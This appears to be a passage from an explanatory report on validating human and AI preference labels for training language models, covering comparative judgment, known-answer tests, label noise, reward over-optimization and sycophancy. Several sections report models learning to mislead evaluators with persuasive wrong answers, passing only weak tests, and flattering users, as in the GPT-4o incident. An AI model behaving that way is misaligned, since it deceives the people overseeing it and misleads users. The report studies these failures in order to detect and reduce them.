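Judges of all four types often mentioned the argument (48% to 66% of the time). Neither experience nor occupation predicted a judge's type, so a school could not get a balanced panel just by mixing teachers with examiners. A judge's type explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in whether an explanation mentioned a given feature. Much of the rest may depend on which two texts are being compared. The same paper cites a study in which judges gave grammar and sentence structure as reasons more often for weak texts, and audience and character more often for strong ones.

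Sickinger and colleagues had 27 judges compare 300 pupils' texts, both overall and separately on task achievement, coherence, grammar and vocabulary. Almost all the reasons the judges gave in questionnaires were relevant, and they gave more detailed reasons when they had judged by dimension. A year later, eight of them judged more texts while thinking aloud.

Six of the eight judges read both texts fairly fully and then compared them. The other two jumped between key passages. They compared 24 and 28 pairs of short texts in the time the others took for 6 to 12. These two had been among the most reliable judges in the first phase, so Sickinger and colleagues consider scanning a good adaptation to the method. But the scanners' records provide the least evidence about the third link. For example, one scanner's entire commentary on a pair was that the right-hand text was clearly better.

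Judges who were asked about one dimension sometimes considered another. While comparing vocabulary, one judge remarked that "the grammar is atrocious". Another found no difference in vocabulary between two texts and considered whether the pupils had spelled "project" with a c or a k. Asking about each dimension separately therefore doesn't rule out a halo effect, and neither does scoring with a rubric.

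Judges' stated reasons are weak evidence. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* points out that judges may hide a reason they know to be improper, or may not know what influenced them. An irrelevant feature such as handwriting can therefore affect the scale without appearing in anyone's explanation. The judges in the Austrian study had a list of the relevant criteria beside them, and the Belgian teachers heard the official goals before they started, so both groups knew what a good reason sounded like. In Wu's experiment, people fluently justified AI responses they had rejected. Nobody in these studies checked whether the text a judge praised for its argument really had the better argument.

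### Judges with and without expertise

A stronger test compares people who should be able to recognize the quality with people who would not be expected to. For *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021), 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians explained in at most 40 words what mathematicians mean by proof. The researchers typed out every answer in the same format. Mathematicians then compared the answers in pairs, as did a group of educated people who had not studied mathematics since age 16.

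| | Mathematicians | Non-mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 29 | 10 |
| Comparisons | 1,941 | 1,740 |
| Median time per comparison | 10.6 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
| Scale separation reliability | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Split-half reliability | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable scale, although each answer appeared in about as many comparisons as it did for the mathematicians. Davies and colleagues conclude that the mathematicians were responding to mathematical content, because both groups could have recognized good prose. Infit would not have exposed the problem, because each group's scale came from its own choices. No judge in either group exceeded the usual limit of two standard deviations above the average.

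The two scales correlated at 0.54, which understates how much the groups had in common. Random error in either scale lowers the correlation between them. To estimate the correlation without that error, an analyst divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The Spearman–Brown formula raises the split-half figures to 0.81 and 0.56 for the full scales, so

0.54 / √(0.81 × 0.56) = 0.80

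This estimate is rough, particularly because one group had only ten people. It suggests the non-mathematicians saw much of what the mathematicians saw, but less consistently. The mathematicians seem to have used knowledge the others lacked, but they may also have rewarded clear prose.

Davies and colleagues also checked what the mathematicians rewarded without asking them. They coded every answer for 15 ideas and used the codes to predict its score. Answers that described proof as an argument or a chain of reasoning scored about 1.5 logits higher than otherwise similar ones, enough to win 82% of comparisons. This is better evidence than the judges' stated reasons because it comes from their choices, but it is correlational. The idea appeared in 80% of the mathematicians' answers and 21% of the students', so some of the 1.5 logits may reflect other strengths of the mathematicians' answers.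 In a separate study of students' summaries of a proof, Davies, Alcock and Jones similarly found that experts gave high scores to summaries that mentioned the proof's logical structure.

Expertise is a matter of degree. Students who judge one another's work tend to be more reliable than outsiders and less reliable than experts, according to a blog post from Loughborough University. A developer can therefore test ordinary labelers on the material they will judge. If nurses agree with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other, nurses can probably label those pairs. The developer should measure agreement separately on pairs that depend on a medical fact, because high agreement on easy pairs can hide poor judgment on the ones that need a doctor.

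### Marks and other outside measures

Researchers often support comparative judgment by correlating its scores with exam marks, grades or scores on a related test. A correlation near zero would be a bad sign. But many people use comparative judgment because they distrust marks, and correlating the two can't show which is better. The correlation of 0.63 between Whitehouse and Pollitt's scale and the real exam marks could mean that the comparisons failed to measure part of the work's quality, that the marks did, or both.

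A high correlation between comparisons and marks can be a worse sign than a moderate one. Suppose real quality has a variance of 1, and comparisons and marks each add random error with a variance of 0.5. In one case, both also reflect a taste for polished prose that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 1.

| | Correlation between comparisons and marks | Correlation of each with real quality |
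|---|---|---|
| Both reward polish | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neither rewards polish | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The biased methods agree better with each other because they share the bias, so someone who saw only the first column would choose the wrong pair.

Researchers disagree about which outside measures indicate quality. Sickinger and colleagues note that some studies treat a text's word count as irrelevant, while another used it as a sign of quality and therefore as evidence of validity. By the latter standard, a labeler who always picked the longer answer would appear to judge quality very well.

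Bramley's editorial describes a similar difficulty in work by Tim Gill. In four small studies, choices inferred from marks predicted pupils' other results better than real pairwise choices did. But those other results were also marks, so the inferred choices may have done better only because marks are better at predicting marks. An outside measure is most convincing when its weaknesses differ from those of the method being checked. For code, such a measure could be whether the program runs correctly, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

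### Tests with a known answer

For AI output, agreement statistics cover much of the first two links. Planted pairs cover half of the third by testing whether labelers respond to irrelevant features. A known-answer test covers the other half by testing whether they respond to the relevant feature. The developer takes pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong, and counts how often labelers pick the correct one.

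Attention checks use known answers to screen individual labelers, while a known-answer test evaluates the whole labeling setup, including the instructions, the time limit and the tools. The test pairs should therefore be as hard as the real pairs, and labelers should not be able to tell which pairs are tests.

Guessing makes the raw result look better than it is. If labelers spot the error with probability d and otherwise guess, then

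accuracy = d + (1 − d) / 2

If judges guess between the two answers whenever they miss an error, an accuracy of 70% means they spot only 40% of the errors. Accuracy below 50% means something about the wrong answers attracts them.

The wrong answer should be the more polished one in half the pairs. Suppose labelers pick the correct answer 90% of the time when it is more polished and 50% of the time when it is less polished, for an average of 70%. The log-odds are 2.2 and 0, so by the same arithmetic as in style control, correctness and polish each contribute 1.1 logits. These labelers do recognize correct answers, but polish affects their choices just as much, which we couldn't tell from the average alone.

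The developer can get correct answers from exam questions, programs with thorough tests, or experts given as much time as they need. Inserting an error into a good answer is easier, but inserted errors may differ from the ones a model makes. These methods all test correctness, so they provide little evidence about whether labelers can recognize a tactful reply or a good poem. Passing a test on arithmetic also doesn't show that a labeler can judge answers about law.

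### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), measured how accurately people judged outputs from models before and after RLHF. It used two small language models that are now long outdated. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators judged one output at a time, without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF yet. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

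After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs in all three setups, although the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
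| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, so the arguments were misleading people. Evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones.

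Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The one written after training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. A labeler who compared the two programs using the evaluator's tests would have preferred the worse one.

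Later work cast doubt on how much of this came from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

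Chandna and colleagues repeated the first setup with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, it learned to do little better than guess, so access to the full story explains much of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown how convincing people would find the 28% of answers that were still wrong. The programming task had milder versions of the same faults, and they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of its result.

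Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Their reply justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies cutting the stories, since a model without the information needed to answer can only learn to sound right. The experiment is still good evidence that hurried people approve persuasive wrong answers, but poor evidence of how often a well-run project trains a model to produce them.

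*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more frequent in a marketplace test. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These results concern the model's phrasing, whereas Wen and colleagues' error rates measure how often evaluators mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

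A known-answer test can go out of date. If training removes the errors that labelers notice, the remaining errors are the ones they miss, and an old test will overstate their current accuracy. The developer should draw new wrong answers from the current model after each round of training.

### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

AI models now outperform most of their possible judges in much of mathematics. A person comparing two advanced proofs may not be able to follow either one, but can still prefer the one that seems clearer and more confident. Other labelers may well share that preference, so high agreement doesn't show that they understood the proofs.

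Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Long proofs are rarely so easy to check, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. If a proof has 100 steps and one is false, a labeler who carefully checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

A labeler who can't judge correctness can still tell whether a response addresses the question, whether they understand the explanation, and whether two responses give different final answers, in which case at least one is wrong. The developer can ask about these separately and offer "can't judge" as an answer to the question about correctness. If the only question is which proof is better, the labeler may treat the clearer proof as the correct one.

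More time helps people who have the skill to judge but are too rushed to use it. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take 12 minutes to read at 300 words a minute. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Time alone can't supply missing knowledge. Davies and colleagues' non-mathematicians spent longer on each pair than the mathematicians did but were less consistent.

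Tools can also help, if they check more than the labeler would. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has about 34. Other tools break a task into parts, or have an AI criticize an answer or debate it with another AI. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A developer can test it on them by giving labelers the same known-answer test with and without the tool. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, labelers have gone from spotting 20% of the errors to spotting 60%. Some pairs should include a mistaken criticism, to show whether labelers check the AI's criticisms or just accept them.

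Experts can judge work that other people can't, but they don't always agree on what counts as good. Davies and colleagues describe a study in which nearly 100 mathematicians assessed five supposed proofs. More than 98% agreed about three of them, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from examples. But 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer, and 39% accepted a purely visual one. A label on either of those two would depend heavily on which mathematician provided it.

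Formal checking removes most of the judgment from one part of the task, deciding whether a proof is correct. If a model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can verify that every step follows from the previous ones and the stated assumptions, so nobody has to be cleverer than the model to check it.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. Suppose someone asks for a proof about every even number above 2, and the model's formal version accidentally also requires the number to be below 2. No such number exists, so almost any claim about such numbers is trivially true, and the computer will accept a worthless proof. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a human expert can more realistically check it, though unfamiliar definitions can still hide a mistake. Whether a proof is illuminating is still a matter of preference, which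 labelers can judge by comparing proofs they understand.

No proof checker like Lean exists for legal advice or medical answers. A developer can break an answer into claims and have specialists check each against its source, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. Both methods are slow and leave parts of the answer unchecked. For those parts, a preference label records which answer seemed better to a judge who could not tell whether it was right.

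## What label errors do to a trained model

Some of the preference labels used to train a model are wrong. The harm to the model depends less on the number of wrong labels than on whether they err in the same direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 90% of careful labelers would prefer answer A to answer B, a gap of 2.20 logits. Now suppose each label has a 20% chance of flipping because of misclicks and lapses of attention. A label favors A if it started that way and did not flip, or started the other way and did:

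0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The data now show a 74% preference for A and a gap of only 1.05 logits. In general, random flips at a rate of ε multiply a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. If ε is below one half, the majority preference stays the same, so enough labels will still reveal the better answer. For nearly even pairs, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

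Suppose instead that labelers never slip but give the longer answer a bonus of 1 logit. If the shorter answer is better by 0.6 logits, labelers would choose it 65% of the time without the bonus, but the bonus puts the longer answer ahead by 0.4 logits, so they choose the longer one 60% of the time. The same reversal happens in every pair where the shorter answer is better by less than 1 logit. If the true gap between the longer and shorter answers averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the bonus reverses the majority preference in a quarter of all pairs.

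Collecting more labels averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones. With 1,000 labels on the pair above, the developer would almost certainly reach the wrong verdict. The same happens even when each training pair has only one label, because the reward model pools labels from many similar pairs.

### How much random error training tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by deliberately adding them. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human labels and treated its labels as correct. They used it to label pairs of responses from a much smaller language model, then corrupted a chosen share of those labels. After training the small model on the resulting data with DPO, they counted how often its responses beat the ones it gave before this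 training.

In the best-known result, adding 10 percentage points of wrong labels can lower the win rate by 30 points. Losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. When less than 30% were wrong, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were random. These results fit the arithmetic of random label flips, since a large dataset can make up for a 2.8-fold loss of information but perhaps not a 100-fold one.

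Real datasets are probably on the shallow part of this curve, if their errors are random. Agreement of 73% between labelers implied that 16% to 27% of labels were wrong, assuming the labelers shared no bias.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also treated a large reward model's judgments as correct, and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when random noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. Under this rule, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons helps slightly more than going from 10,000 to 100,000, so each additional label adds less than the one before.

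Neither experiment added errors that favored one kind of answer. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment, the ground truth came from human labels, so any bias that most labelers shared counted as correct. The results are reassuring about misclicks, but they don't show how a shared preference for longer answers would affect a model.

### Why optimization makes errors worse

A reward model may score ordinary answers accurately, but training moves the language model toward whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model overrates. In reward over-optimization, the reward score keeps rising while the answers' real quality levels off and then falls.

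The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error both follow a normal curve with a variance of 1. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean will then have an expected true quality only 1.5 points above the mean, because half the variation in scores is error. Selecting from more answers still improves quality, but only half as much as it raises the score.

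Normally distributed random error therefore can't explain a fall in quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out. They did observe a fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones on comparisons it had labeled. These labels contained no errors, because the response with the higher true score always won. As they selected harder against the smaller models' scores, the true score rose, peaked and declined. For best-of-N selection, it followed

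true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score rises from about 0.75 for the best of 6 answers to 1.0 for the best of 150, then falls to 0.75 for the best of 22,000.

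Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length even after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Their formulas also suggest that collecting labels on the new answers during training would help.

The number of comparisons also affects how far a developer can safely optimize a model. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL divergence in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-N selection, that means choosing from roughly ten times as many answers when there are ten times as many comparisons.

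These remedies address the reward model's own mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that human labelers' choices also differ from what the labelers really want, a problem their experiment leaves out. If labelers give length a bonus of 1 logit, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will reproduce the bonus, and selecting answers by its scores will favor long ones no matter how much data there is.

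Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimization in RLHF, DPO and selection among finished answers.

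### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. It is the best-documented example of how training can amplify labelers' preferences.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzes Anthropic's data on helpfulness. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether labelers would prefer a response. Labelers also tended to prefer truthful responses.

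*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether labelers reward agreement even when the user is wrong. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then calculated how much more often labelers chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The data came from Anthropic, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the last of which contains choices by people in five countries.

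| Gap in favor of agreement (percentage points) | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is appropriate because users are often right. The large exception is Arena voters' preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people who judge answers to their own prompts may share the mistake in the prompt and so prefer an answer that repeats it. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

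Best-of-N selection can turn a weak labeler preference into a strong effect because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose labelers choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time, and the reward model learns to score every agreeing answer 0.2 logits higher than every correcting one. If the language model agrees with the mistake in 30% of its answers, and the answers differ in no other way, the highest-scoring of eight answers will agree whenever at least one of them does, which is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94% of the time. Real answers differ in other ways that affect their scores, so the effect will be smaller, but even a small advantage can still decide which answer is selected.

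Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization increases sycophancy when answers that agree with a user's mistake are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. When optimization is mild, this depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers get the higher average reward. That in turn depends on the average log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one, so near-unanimous choices on a few pairs can outweigh a mild preference on many. Suppose labelers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction.

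One study measured how often reward models favor agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses generated for each prompt. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. In a separate test with ordinary responses, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the rest. The same reward model can thus make a language model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

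A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy, but do not test it in training. Applying the penalty also requires software that reliably detects such agreement, which is difficult when a response agrees only by what it leaves out.

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it had finished releasing three days earlier. The updated model flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account from the company, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI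 believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the sycophancy. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on the new reward because both measured users' immediate approval. OpenAI changed several things at once and gives no figures, so its account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. Users also give a thumbs-up to a single answer rather than choosing between two, though a preference for agreement can affect both kinds of judgment.

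### Reward models as a check on labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in Anthropic's preference data with a committee of eight reward models, all among the top performers on a public benchmark. For each pair of responses, they counted how many of the models gave the higher score to the one the labeler had preferred.

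| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

More than 25% of the labels had little or no support from the committee. How likely those labels are to be wrong depends on how independent the eight models' mistakes are. If each model were right 75% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all eight would disagree with a correct label only about 15 times in a million. But reward models are often trained on similar data. If all eight score long answers too highly, their votes together give little more information than one vote. The committee would then support labels from people who share the bias and disagree with labels from people who don't. Infit has the same problem when most judges are wrong.

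Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups again, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. For pairs where all eight models had disagreed with the original label, these annotators mostly agreed with the models. In one such pair, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original labeler had preferred a response that advised asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

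The other disagreements were less clear. Some were matters of taste, such as whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question. In the harmlessness data, the original labelers often had to choose between two responses that the annotators considered bad. A unanimous rejection is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but not all of the 18.7% of labels supported by only one to three models are errors.

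Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that all eight models had rejected and removed the harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models supported. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original data. The judge was GPT-4o, which may have some of the same biases as the committee. Accuracy at predicting labels also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and cleaning removes some of the hardest pairs. Pairs with independently verified answers would be a fairer test of both the labels and the committee.

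### What noise-robust training assumes

If a developer knows the rate of random flips, the original preference is easy to recover:

true preference = (observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the example at the start, (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives the original 90%. Noise-robust training methods use the same model of flips. Two variants of DPO, called cDPO and rDPO, assume the same flip rate for every pair. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model rates them. Their method multiplies a label's usual influence on training by

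(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice. With ε at 0.2, a label that the model considers 90% likely keeps 73% of its influence, and one that it considers 10% likely keeps only 23%. If ε is above 0.5, the method can train the model toward the opposite choice.

This method still assumes that an error is equally likely in either direction. It uses the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which response is longer. It can therefore learn that labelers make more mistakes on long responses, but not that the mistakes favor the longer one.

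Correcting for random flips can make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example, a worse but longer answer got 60% of the labels because of the length bonus. A developer who assumed a 20% flip rate would raise that share to (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 67%.

These methods can still help, as *RE-PO* did on MultiPref, and so can simple filtering. Gao, Alon and Metzler got consistent gains by keeping only the pairs on which the better response was at least 80% likely to win, although this discarded more than half the data. Filtering worked when the errors were concentrated in close pairs, but not when every label was equally likely to flip. They calculated those probabilities with the same reward model that determined which response was better, so a developer without such a model should expect smaller gains.

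To remove a systematic error, the developer needs outside information about its direction. Planted pairs can provide this information for length or formatting, and known-answer tests can provide it for factual mistakes.

### Labels and rubrics from AI

An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite error rates of 15–34% for AI judges on one benchmark and 19–37% for crowdworkers. A single AI judge also applies the same preferences to every pair, so a reward model trained on its labels can learn a stronger bias than one trained on labels from many people.

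Developers can also have an AI grade responses against a written rubric, whose wording can introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

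They then trained a small language model separately on each rubric. Models trained on the rubrics that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the two kinds of rubric grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. For 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. Rubrics can therefore introduce sycophancy by accident, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked values that were likely to cause it.

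Rewards can avoid labelers' biases when software can check the result. Lambert describes making preference pairs automatically, such as by ranking a correct solution to a math problem above an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", the developer can generate one response with the instruction and one without it, then use a simple program to confirm which one obeys. A confident tone doesn't affect such a check. But the check covers only what the program tests. In the coding experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing the two simplest tests produced programs whose faults people were more likely to miss.

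Where no program can check the answer, a developer can at least measure an AI judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a model's score with a smaller set of answers that people have also judged:

corrected score = (share accepted + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Here a is the share of correct answers that the AI judge accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a is 90%, r is 70%, and the judge accepts 60% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

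Lee and colleagues treat the human verdicts as the truth, so the corrected 50% is an estimate of how many answers people would accept. If people accept persuasive wrong answers, the corrected score will include them. Using answers that experts or software have verified would avoid this, but only for questions with verifiable answers.
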